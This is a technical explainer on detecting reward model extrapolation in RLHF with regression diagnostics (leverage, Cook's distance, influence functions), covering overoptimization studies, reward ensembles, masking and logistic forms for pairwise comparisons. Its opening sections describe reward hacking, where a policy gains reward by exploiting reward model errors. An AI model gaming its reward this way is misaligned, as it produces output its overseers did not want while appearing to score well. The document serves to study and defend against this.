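# Leverage, Cook's distance and influence functions as detectors of reward model extrapolation

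## What does it mean for a reward model to extrapolate?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Nobody can read every answer the model produces during training, so developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model learns from a finite set of judged answers, but training against it tends to produce answers unlike that set, and its scores for those answers can be badly wrong without any outward sign. Statisticians have long had tools for finding where a fitted model has little data to go on, or where it depends too heavily on a single observation. Three of these tools are leverage, Cook's distance and influence functions, and researchers have begun to use them or close relatives to work out which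 reward model scores are reliable.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually start with a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Good answers are expensive to write, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers next collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt x with two responses and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of judgments by 1,500 people in 75 countries, in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the label does not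 record whether the name, the length or the caution decided it. Annotators also often disagree with each other. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement at 60–75%.

The reward model gives a response y to a prompt x a score r(x,y). The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

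A one-point lead thus means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a three-point lead means a 95% chance. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)) over the comparisons, where y⁺ is the response that the annotator preferred. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it. A score of 4.2 therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

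Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with a linear layer that produces a single number. The rest of the network turns the prompt x and response y into a vector φ(x,y), the embedding, which has 4,096 entries in a model such as LLaMA 7B. The new layer, with weights w, then computes the score r(x,y) = wᵀφ(x,y). If we hold the embedding fixed, fitting w is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences φ(x,y⁺) − φ(x,y⁻), so we can use diagnostics made for regression.

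In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) defend the split between embedding and head by arguing that the embedding gets its generality from pretraining on vast amounts of text, whereas the head depends strictly on the preference data. If so, unreliable scores should come mostly from the head. This is a simplification, since developers normally train the whole network on the comparisons, including the embedding.

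### Optimizing against the score

In the last stage the language model becomes the policy. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_SFT).

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the SFT model's. The coefficient τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the SFT model. In theory, the best policy under this objective multiplies the SFT model's probability for each response by exp(r/τ) and rescales. Errors in the score therefore have an exponential effect on probability. If a response's score is too high by 3τ, its probability relative to other responses becomes about twenty times what it should be.

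Best-of-n sampling is simpler and needs no further training. It draws n responses from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest score. The usual formula for its divergence from the SFT model is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 12,500 draws give only about 8.4 nats (units of natural logarithm).

Optimizing a policy against a reward model produces responses that differ from the ones annotators compared. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe strong optimization as a push into regions of the output space that the evaluator's training data represent only weakly. High accuracy on held-out comparisons gives little assurance that the reward model scores these responses correctly, because those comparisons come from the old distribution. Optimization moves the policy toward responses with high scores, including those that score high by mistake. Reward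 hacking means gaining reward by exploiting such mistakes.

In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, and it is now common to use these checks for reinforcement learning instead of learned scores. Liu and colleagues regard this as a complement to RLHF, since no program can check tone or general helpfulness.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of what happens when policies are optimized against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher score as preferred. They held out a tenth of these labels for testing and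 used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A smaller model's score was the proxy reward. They then optimized policies against the proxy reward and measured how the gold reward changed.

It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. This pattern is overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

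- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients depend on the proxy's size and data. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it later predicted the results of a run with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

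If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold reward on average, though more slowly than the proxy score because some of the selection would favor noise. Gao and colleagues expected the fall in gold reward to come mainly from the proxy failing outside its training distribution. Their example is answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the benefit has stopped. This was their interpretation of the curve, and they did not trace individual failures back to missing data.

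In their experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that the gold reward at a given divergence was the same with or without it. They warned that this result could depend on training settings. Coste and colleagues repeated the set-up with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They found that a large enough KL penalty did remove overoptimization, but also significantly reduced performance. The problem with the penalty is that divergence measures how far the policy has moved, not whether the comparisons support the move. For example, a policy can move far in directions unrelated to reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

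The 2022 curve has since held up in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. There, models with less capacity or a smaller KL budget extrapolated more strongly along simple features such as length. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes evidence from human labels, a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained one reward model on each half. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used to train the policy no longer carried over to the other.

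Gao and colleagues found no clean scaling law for the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). M comparisons include at most 2M responses. In their model each response has an independent Gaussian reward, so the labels carry no information about any other response, and a policy can do no better than pick the best response that was compared. The expected maximum of N Gaussian draws grows as √(2 log N), which explains the log M term.

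Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). With noiseless labels, √log M explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold reward. Over that range, M grows 500-fold but √log M grows by only about 40%. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with log M, because the comparisons contain no information to guide optimization beyond that point. The tests selected or reweighted sampled responses, so they do not cover policies trained by reinforcement learning.

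### Poorly determined, new, or wrong

In that model, every response outside the comparisons is equally unknown. Real reward models do better because responses share features, so a comparison between two answers about tax law can inform the score of an answer about gardening. A definition of extrapolation ought to capture how far this sharing reaches.

A reward model extrapolates when its training data poorly determine a response's score, meaning that the model could be changed to give a very different score and still fit the training comparisons about as well. For example, suppose the model has a linear head and the two responses in each training pair hardly ever differ along some direction of the embedding space. The comparisons then barely constrain the weight in that direction, so its value comes from the initialization or the regularizer. A policy sample that lies far along that direction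 therefore gets a largely arbitrary score.

A response can be new in wording and subject without requiring the reward model to extrapolate, because it may combine features whose value the comparisons have already settled. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) provides a related example, though its reward came from a judge model's estimate that an answer is correct, not from a model trained on preferences. The experiment checked all 25,600 answers of each training run against an answer key. Neither the policy's answers nor the key had been used to calibrate the judge, yet over 100 training steps the reward stayed only 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. A hundred steps on questions with checkable answers is a mild test, but it shows that new answers need not have unreliable scores.

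Wrong labels are also distinct from extrapolation. If annotators consistently prefer confident falsehoods, the data firmly determine a high score for those falsehoods, and more labels from the same annotators would only reinforce the error. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up leaves out this gap between what annotators choose and what people want.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a case between the two. It attributes overoptimization to a reward model too simple to match human judgment everywhere. Such a model learns the best fit for the responses it was trained on, and that fit gets worse as the policy moves away from them, even with unlimited data. The policy has moved, as in extrapolation, but the estimate is precise.

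### Ensembles and the case for something cheaper

The best direct evidence that reward models extrapolate in the narrow sense comes from training many of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each, varying only the random seeds. Their accuracies on held-out summary comparisons were nearly identical, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 sampled responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Their rankings of the policy's responses diverged further during reinforcement learning, most when the KL penalty was weak. Because the models fit the preference data equally well, the data could not have determined the scores on which they disagree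 this much.

A reward ensemble turns this observation into a measurement. One trains several reward models separately, uses their mean as the score and treats their disagreement as the uncertainty. Coste and colleagues trained five models on the same data with different seeds. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, ensembles are the most common approach. However, each model could add its own constant to its scores for all the responses to a prompt, which would make the disagreement meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

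Ensembles also fail to detect mistakes that their members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging removes independent errors but leaves any common bias. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models from a single pretraining run agreed with each other more than models from different runs did, and they overrated the same responses. Ensembles that repeat only the fine-tuning, which takes less compute than repeating the pretraining too, therefore understate the uncertainty.

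The more immediate obstacle is that every ensemble member has to be trained, kept in memory and run on each policy sample. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, judge full ensembles infeasible for sufficiently large models and let the members share one network with separate linear heads. Another option is to keep a single reward model. An ordinary reward model doesn't output its own uncertainty, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, but a formula applied to its last layer can estimate it with a single forward pass and a matrix–vector product. With an embedding of 4,096 entries, the matrix holds about 17 million numbers, compared with some 7 billion parameters for each extra reward model. Zhang and colleagues compute the matrix once from the training embeddings and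 reuse it for every policy sample. This method doesn't capture uncertainty in the embedding itself, which is where the models from different pretraining runs diverged.

A diagnostic computed from one trained model could help with three practical questions:

- Is this score poorly supported? Leverage addresses this from the position of the response among the training features, with no label needed.
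- Which training comparisons support it? Influence functions estimate how the score would shift if one comparison counted for slightly more.
- Would a label here change the model? Position alone cannot settle this, because a label that merely confirms the prediction moves the fit very little. Cook's distance takes both into account, but it requires a label, and a policy sample normally has none.

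## What do leverage and Cook's distance measure in a linear regression?

Statisticians worked out both measures for ordinary linear regression, where they have exact formulas. A regression of this kind predicts a measured outcome y from a vector x of p features. (These are the textbook meanings of x and y, which are not a prompt and a response here.) Each outcome equals xᵀβ plus noise, where β holds the unknown coefficients and the noise terms are independent with variance σ². Given n observations, we can stack the feature vectors as the rows of a matrix X and the outcomes in a vector y. Least squares then chooses the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared residuals:

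β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

XᵀX is the Gram matrix, the sum of xxᵀ over all observations. For a reward model's linear head, x is the embedding. Fitting the head to comparisons requires a logistic version of these formulas.

### Leverage

Multiplying β̂ by X gives the fitted values:

ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

H is called the hat matrix because it turns y into ŷ (y-hat), the fitted values. *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA* (Hoaglin and Welsch, 1978) credits the name to John Tukey. The entry in row i and column j is the amount by which fitted value i rises when outcome j rises by one. The diagonal entry h = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ is the leverage of observation i. If an observation has leverage 0.6, adding one to its outcome raises its own fitted value by 0.6. H depends only on the features, so a researcher can compute leverage before measuring any outcomes.

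H is symmetric and equals its own square, so each diagonal entry equals its own square plus the squares of the other entries in its row. Leverage must therefore lie between 0 and 1. The n leverages add up to p, so their average is p/n. If an observation has a leverage of 1, the fit passes exactly through it whatever its outcome, and in effect one parameter is used only to fit that observation.

The same formula works for a new point x that is not in the data:

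h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

The prediction at a point x, xᵀβ̂, is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes, with weights X(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹x, or σ²h, where h is the leverage. Leverage is therefore the prediction's variance divided by the noise variance. For a new point it has no upper limit. When it exceeds 1, the prediction estimates the average outcome at x less precisely than one noisy measurement there would.

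The leverage h of a point x also measures how poorly the data determine its score, which is one sense of extrapolation. If the coefficients can move away from β̂ as long as the sum of squared residuals grows by no more than c, the prediction at x can change by at most √(c·h).

### Ordinary features in an unusual combination

Take 100 observations of two features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The model has no intercept. The Gram matrix is

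XᵀX = [[100, 90], [90, 100]],

and inverting it gives the leverage of any point (a, b) as (100a² − 180ab + 100b²)/1900. At (1, 1) this is 20/1900, or 1/95, about half the average leverage of 0.02. At (1, −1) it is 380/1900, or 0.2, ten times the average. In both cases each feature is one standard deviation from its mean, which is entirely ordinary. What is unusual about (1, −1) is the combination. The two features nearly always rise and fall together, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.45, and at (1, −1) the difference is 2. The observations contain little information about what happens when the features part ways. Further out in the same direction, at (3, −3), leverage reaches 1.8.

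Checking each feature against its observed range does not reveal this hidden extrapolation, and Hoaglin and Welsch point out that with more than two features, even scatter plots of every pair can miss it. In their example, the strength of ten wooden beams is predicted from specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 4 is not extreme on either feature, but it is light and dry, while the other light beams are moist. It has the highest leverage of the ten, 0.604. Without it, the data would hardly distinguish the effect of moisture from that of specific gravity.

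Optimizing a fitted model tends to lead to high-leverage points. Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, fitted a linear regression that predicts diabetes progression from ten patient measurements. They then searched for the combination with the highest predicted value, keeping every measurement within its observed range. The combination they found had a leverage of 8.62, while the highest in the training data was 0.18. It paired high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is impossible because the total includes LDL. This kind of result is likely because a linear prediction over a box of allowed values is highest at a corner, and when features are correlated, most corners contain no data. Optimizing a policy for the highest reward model score is a similar search over responses.

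Most regressions include an intercept, which amounts to an extra feature that always equals 1. Leverage is then a rescaled distance from the centre of the data. To derive this, subtract the mean x̄ from the other features, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The column of ones is now orthogonal to the rest, so the Gram matrix splits into two blocks: n for the intercept, and (n − 1)S for the other features, where S is their sample covariance matrix. Inverting each block separately gives

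h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1), where D² = (x − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(x − x̄).

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x lies from the mean relative to the spread of the data in that direction. Adding an intercept to the example raises the leverage of (1, −1) from 0.2 to 0.21. The Mahalanobis distance of (1, −1) is 4.45, compared with 1.02 for (1, 1).

The identity suggests a version of leverage for models other than linear regression, since computing D doesn't require knowing how the model works. Ash and colleagues use D this way for neural networks, shrinking the covariance matrix towards a diagonal one so that it stays invertible when features outnumber observations. Outside linear regression, though, D is no longer exactly linked to the variance of the prediction. In their simulations with 100 features, the method also missed many extrapolated points when there were far fewer observations than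 features.

### Cook's distance

High leverage gives an observation the potential to change the fit, but whether it does so depends on its outcome. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted a single number for the actual effect. Refit the model without observation i, call the new coefficients β̂₍ᵢ₎, and compute

C = (β̂ − β̂₍ᵢ₎)ᵀXᵀX(β̂ − β̂₍ᵢ₎) / (p·s²),

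where s² estimates the noise variance from the residuals. The numerator is the sum of the squared changes in all n fitted values. This seems to require a separate regression for every observation, but a standard matrix identity avoids that. If e is the residual of observation i in the full fit, then

β̂ − β̂₍ᵢ₎ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ · e/(1 − h),

and substituting this into the definition gives

C = e²h / (p·s²·(1 − h)²).

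Dividing by 1 − h corrects for the observation's effect on its own fitted value. A high-leverage observation pulls the fit towards itself, which makes its residual misleadingly small. The error at that point would be e/(1 − h) if the model were fitted without the observation, so a residual of 1 at a leverage of 0.9 corresponds to an error of 10.

Cook gives four hypothetical observations with the same Cook's distance to show how leverage and residual size trade off. Their leverages are 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and their residuals, each divided by its own standard error, are 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.2. Only the last two look like outliers in their outcomes. He also analysed a dataset on American employment from 1947 to 1962. The most influential year, 1951, had neither the largest standardized residual nor the highest leverage.

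The beams show the same thing with real measurements. Beam 6 has the largest absolute residual but a leverage of only 0.148, and its Cook's distance, based on Hoaglin and Welsch's figures, is about 0.2. Beam 4 has the highest leverage but an unremarkable residual, and its distance is about 0.5. Beam 1 has a large residual and a leverage of 0.418, and its distance is about 1.1. Dropping beam 1 or beam 4 moves each coefficient by roughly 1 to 1.5 standard errors, while dropping beam 6 has about a quarter of that effect.

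### What a new label would change

Cook's distance looks back at an observation already in the data. We can also ask how far the fit would move if someone measured the outcome at a new point x and added it. Let r be the prediction error there, the new outcome minus xᵀβ̂, and let h be the leverage of x before the addition. Adding the point changes the Gram matrix to XᵀX + xxᵀ. In the enlarged dataset, the point's leverage is h/(1 + h) and its residual is r/(1 + h). Putting these into Cook's formula gives

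C = r²h / ((1 + h)·p·s²).

*Guarded Readmission Weighting for Robust Single-Index Frechet Regression* (2026) uses a distance with the same h/(1 + h) factor for a related purpose. The method first fits a model without suspicious observations, then readmits those that would barely change it.

In the two-feature example, suppose s² is fixed at 1 and the new outcome at (1, 1) is 4 higher than predicted. Cook's distance is then 16 × (1/96) / 2, or 1/12. At (1, −1), an error of 1 gives (0.2/1.2) / 2, which is also 1/12. By this measure, an error of 4 in the well-covered direction moves the fit as much as an error of 1 in the poorly covered one. Each coefficient moves four times as far in the second case, by 1/12 instead of 1/48, but the original data determined the coefficients less precisely in that direction. The two distances are equal here because s² is held fixed. If we re-estimated s² from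 the enlarged dataset, the error of 4 would raise it by about 15% and so reduce its own Cook's distance.

Cook's distance depends on the residual r, which is unknown until a sample is labeled, so only leverage can screen unlabeled policy samples. Once a sample is labeled, Cook's distance can show whether the label changed the model much. Before optimization starts, it can also help identify training comparisons on which the model depends heavily.

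Leverage can be used to forecast Cook's distance. If the linear model is correct, r has mean 0 and variance σ²(1 + h), so with s² close to σ² the expected Cook's distance of a new label is h/p. That is 0.1 at (1, −1) and about 0.005 at (1, 1). The forecast assumes that the model holds at x, and this assumption is least trustworthy far from the data. If the true relationship bends beyond the observations, the actual error can be many times larger than σ²(1 + h) implies. A label that confirms a high-leverage prediction barely changes the fit but makes it more certain.

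### Where to draw the line

Hoaglin and Welsch suggest, as a rule of thumb, treating leverage above 2p/n, twice the average, as high. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch proposed the same cut-off in 1980, according to the software guide *Hat Matrix Diagonal*. Welsch and Kuh justify it in a 1977 working paper, *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, by showing that a simple function of leverage follows an F distribution if the features are Gaussian. For moderate n and p, the 95th percentile of that distribution is near 2, which corresponds to a leverage of roughly 2p/n, so the cut-off flags about one in twenty ordinary observations. Other cut-offs are just as common. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for diagnostic measures in Fit Regression Model* gives 3p/n, or 0.99 if that is smaller.

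A common cutoff for new points is the highest leverage in the training data, and points above it count as extrapolation. Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015), in *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions*, trace this test to Cook and extend it to the models ecologists use to estimate animal numbers. In one simulated survey, most of the sampling took place near a base camp, and the model overestimated the total population by 57%. Within the area that passed the test, the overestimate was 16%. They picked this case to illustrate bad extrapolation, so the improvement is not typical. They also show that whether a point passes depends on the features in the model. With one variable and a straight line, every value between the smallest and largest observation passes. Adding a squared term can make values in a gap between observations fail.

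In the two-feature example, 2p/n is 0.04 and 3p/n is 0.06, so the leverage of (1, −1) exceeds both cutoffs. The training maximum is a less reliable cutoff because it can depend on a single observation. If the 100 observations included a stray one at (1.5, −1.5), its leverage would be 0.45, and (1, −1) would fall below the maximum and not be flagged.

All these rules work poorly when p is close to n, as it can be with an embedding of thousands of entries. With 4,096 features and 5,000 observations, 2p/n is 1.64, which no training observation can reach. The average training leverage is 0.82, but an observation with that leverage would have a leverage of about 4.5 if it were left out of the Gram matrix. Nearly every new point would therefore exceed the training maximum, even if it came from the same source as the training data. A fairer baseline is the leverage of held-out points from that source,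 because they haven't contributed to the matrix either.

Cut-offs for Cook's distance vary even more. Cook used an F distribution to convert each distance into a confidence region for the coefficients, with the estimate moving to the edge of that region when the observation is removed. He preferred that no single observation move the estimate beyond the 10% region. Saylor Academy's *Influential Observations* gives a common cut-off of 1, to be applied "judiciously and not thoughtlessly". Others use 4/n. The value of 1/12 in the example corresponds to an 8% region and is far below 1, but it is twice the 4/n cut-off. *Model-Agnostic Influential Outlier Detection for Mixed Effects and Multi-Level Models* (2026) tested 4/n on simulated school data with three planted outliers among the students. The rule flagged 28 students, including all three outliers.

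The disagreement is partly about what a cut-off is for. A fixed cut-off such as 1 flags almost nothing in a large dataset, because each observation has little effect on the fit. A cut-off that shrinks as n grows keeps flagging the most unusual observations, however small their effect. For changes in a single coefficient, measured in standard errors, Belsley, Kuh and Welsch recommended 2 as a general cut-off and 2/√n to adjust for sample size, according to SAS's *The REG Procedure*. Hoaglin and Welsch treat any flag as a reason to investigate, and warn against discarding observations automatically.

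### Outliers that hide each other

Both measures are calculated for one observation at a time, so they can fail to detect a group of similar outliers. Suppose twenty observations at (1, −1) join the original 100, each with an outcome 4 higher than the original model predicted. The leverage of each is now 0.2/(1 + 20 × 0.2), or 0.04, which is below the 3p/n cut-off of 0.05. Together they raise the prediction at (1, −1) by 3.2, so each has a residual of only 0.8. Removing all twenty would lower that prediction by the full 3.2, but removing any one lowers it by only about 0.03, because the other nineteen still raise it. With s² still at 1, each has a Cook's distance of 0.014, less than half of the 4/n cut-off.

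Statisticians call this masking. In 1977, Welsch and Kuh considered removing the worst observation, recomputing the diagnostics and repeating, but acknowledged that this does not fully solve the problem. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) credits Belsley, Kuh and Welsch with a stepwise procedure for finding influential groups, and cites later work showing that masking distorts Cook's distance. The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness, since a group of outliers shifts the mean and inflates the covariance used to compute it. As one remedy, SAS's *Combining Robust Residual and Robust Distance* describes calculating a second set of distances with robust estimates of the centre and spread, which a minority of outliers cannot distort as easily.

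The effect of a known group is easy to calculate. The formula in *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) sums x times the residual over the group, then multiplies the sum by the inverse Gram matrix of the remaining observations. For the twenty outliers, the sum is 16 times (1, −1), which changes the prediction at (1, −1) by 16 × 0.2, or 3.2, as before. Finding the group is harder, because there are about 3 × 10²² ways to choose 20 observations out of 120. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) addresses this search and explains that ranking observations individually can fail because some matter only in combination, and others have a visible effect only after their neighbours are removed.

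Masking is a risk among a reward model's training comparisons. If one annotator rewards the same quirk in hundreds of similar responses, no single label stands out, and policy samples with that quirk also have low leverage. Unlabelled policy samples cannot mask each other, because the Gram matrix contains only training features. A policy can therefore produce the same odd response thousands of times without lowering that response's leverage.

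## What does leverage say about a reward learned from pairwise comparisons?

Linear regression uses a measured outcome for each observation, whereas a reward model is trained only on annotators' choices between two responses. Leverage and Cook's distance still apply, but they need a different Gram matrix. Using the wrong one can make an arbitrary score look well supported.

### Logistic regression on differences

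With the embedding held fixed, fitting the head is a logistic regression on the differences z = φ(x,y⁺) − φ(x,y⁻), with no intercept, and the fitted probability of the annotator's choice is p = σ(wᵀz). (From here on, p is a probability and d is the number of features.) The loss on one comparison is −log p. Its gradient with respect to w is −(1 − p)z, and its curvature is p(1 − p)zzᵀ. Adding up the curvature over all comparisons, plus λI for a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on the weights, gives the information matrix:

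A = Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ + λI.

Curvature measures information because when the loss is sharply curved, even small changes in the weights make the fit noticeably worse. With many comparisons and a negligible penalty, the fitted weights are approximately Gaussian around the true ones, with covariance A⁻¹. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies this standard result to the last layer of a reward model. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes neither zzᵀ nor p(1 − p), so the labels affect A only through the fitted weights.

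The factor p(1 − p) has no counterpart in ordinary linear regression. It is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.0099 for a pair predicted at 99%, so the latter carries about 1/25 the weight of an even pair. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score difference by each annotator's reliability, β. This multiplies the information in an even pair by β², so an annotator with half the reliability contributes a quarter as much.

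Suppose there are 200 comparisons and two features. In 100 of them, the responses differ by one unit on the first feature only, and annotators split 50 to 50. In the other 100, they differ by one unit on the second feature only, and annotators prefer the response with more of it 99 times. Without a penalty, the fitted weights are 0 and log 99, or 4.6. The diagonal entries of A are 25 and 0.99, so the standard errors of the weights are 0.2 and 1.0. The second set of comparisons clearly shows which response is better, but gives only a rough estimate of the difference in reward. A weight of 3.6 implies a 97% preference and a weight of 5.6 implies 99.6%, which are hard to distinguish with a hundred comparisons. If a policy sample is ten units higher on the second feature, its predicted reward rises by 46, with a standard error of 10.

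Some implementations leave out the weights p(1 − p). *RewardUQ* does so because the weights change whenever w does, and recomputing the whole sum after each new batch of labels takes a lot of compute. In the example, the unweighted sum is 100 for both features, so they look equally well determined.

### Leverage and Cook's distance for a choice

Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, extended the regression diagnostics to logistic models. The idea is to multiply each row z by √(p(1 − p)), after which the fit behaves like least squares near its solution. The leverage of a training pair is then

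h = p(1 − p) · zᵀA⁻¹z.

Without a penalty, these leverages add up to d, as in linear regression. In the example, all 200 pairs have a leverage of 0.01, even though one weight has five times the standard error of the other, because the factor in front cancels the difference. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* warns that when a predicted probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9, this kind of leverage is no longer a good measure of distance from the data.

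For policy samples it is better to drop the factor. Let u be the difference between the embeddings of a policy sample and a reference response to the same prompt. Then

h = uᵀA⁻¹u

is approximately the variance of the difference between their scores, and √h is its standard error in points. Keeping the factor would hide the cases that matter most. A sample that beats the reference by 4.6 points has p = 0.99, so the factor would make its leverage 25 times smaller than that of an equally uncertain sample that ties with the reference. Optimization looks for samples with large leads.

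Cook's distance also has a logistic form, which Rodríguez, in *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data*, sets out. With p the fitted probability of the choice the annotator actually made, and h the leverage of the training pair, it is

C = ((1 − p)/p) · h / (d(1 − h)²).

Cook's distance is about 0.5 for the one choice that went against the other 99, where (1 − p)/p is 99, and about 0.00005 for each of the others.

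The formula approximates a refit by taking one step of the fitting algorithm from the full fit, and one step can fall far short of the actual refit. In the example, it predicts that removing the dissenting choice would raise the second weight from 4.6 to 5.6. But the remaining 99 choices are unanimous, so without a penalty the best-fitting weight is infinite.

### Why a score needs a reference response

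Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine a constant that the reward model adds to all its scores for that prompt. Anything the two embeddings share, such as a component that encodes the topic, cancels in their difference z. A linear head can still appear to determine the constant if the shared component lies in a direction along which responses to other prompts differ. The value then comes from the assumption of linearity, since no annotator compared responses across prompts.

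Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example in which one prompt has two responses, with embeddings (1,1) and (1,0). Their difference is (0,1), so comparing them gives no information about the first weight. With one comparison and a penalty of λ = 0.01, and leaving out the factor p(1 − p), the first response has a leverage of 1/0.01 + 1/1.01, or about 101. This grows without limit as λ shrinks. The difference between the two responses has a leverage of 1/1.01, or about 0.99, which stays below 1 however small λ is.

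The figure of 101 is correct for the level of the score, which is undetermined. But a policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, and their common level doesn't affect which one it should choose. A useful measure of uncertainty should therefore apply to differences in reward, and Liu and colleagues describe confidence intervals for such differences.

*RewardUQ* tests a method that mixes the two approaches by building the matrix from differences but computing each response's uncertainty from its own embedding. To bound the probability that one response beats another, the method combines the upper limit of one score with the lower limit of the other, which adds the two uncertainties. In the example above, the uncertainties are 10.05 and 10, which add to about 20, while the standard error of the difference is about 1. Even so, *RewardUQ* ranked this method highest in most of its settings.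 One possible reason is that the experiments tuned the regularization, and a larger λ shrinks the contribution of the shared component.

Leverage also depends on the reference response. If that response is unlike anything in the comparisons, even ordinary policy samples will have high leverage. A response from the SFT model is a natural choice when the annotators compared responses from that model.

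### Two ways to add up the embeddings

A Gram matrix for comparisons can use the difference between the two embeddings in each pair, or it can treat them as two separate observations. These choices can give opposite results. Take one pair with embeddings (5,1) and (5,−1), and leave out the weights and the penalty:

- summed separately: [[50, 0], [0, 2]]
- differenced: [[0, 0], [0, 4]]

Under the separate sum, the first feature is much better covered than the second. But the responses are identical on the first feature, so the annotator's choice contains no information about its weight. Suppose a policy sample differs from its reference by (3,0). With a penalty of 0.01, its leverage is 0.18 under the separate sum and 900 under the differenced one. The 900 is the variance that the penalty implies for the score difference before any comparisons are observed.

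The relationship between the two sums is exact. For embeddings a and b with midpoint m = (a + b)/2,

aaᵀ + bbᵀ = ½(a − b)(a − b)ᵀ + 2mmᵀ.

The separate sum is therefore half the differenced sum plus a term for the midpoints, which the labels contain no information about. Apart from a small adjustment to the penalty, leverage under the separate sum is at most twice the differenced leverage, but it can be smaller than the differenced leverage by any factor.

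This can easily matter in practice. Suppose half of the training prompts are in English and half in French, and both responses always use the language of the prompt. Let one feature be 5 for English text and −5 for French. With 1,000 pairs, the separate sum has 2,000 × 25 = 50,000 in that feature's position, and the differenced sum has zero. If a policy starts answering English prompts in French, its responses differ from their references by 10 on this feature. The separate sum gives this change a leverage of only 100/50,000 = 0.002, although no annotator compared an English answer with a French one. Subtracting the overall mean doesn't help, because the mean is already zero. A Mahalanobis distance computed from all the training embeddings together has the same problem. Subtracting each pair's midpoint fixes this, because the resulting sum is half the differenced sum.

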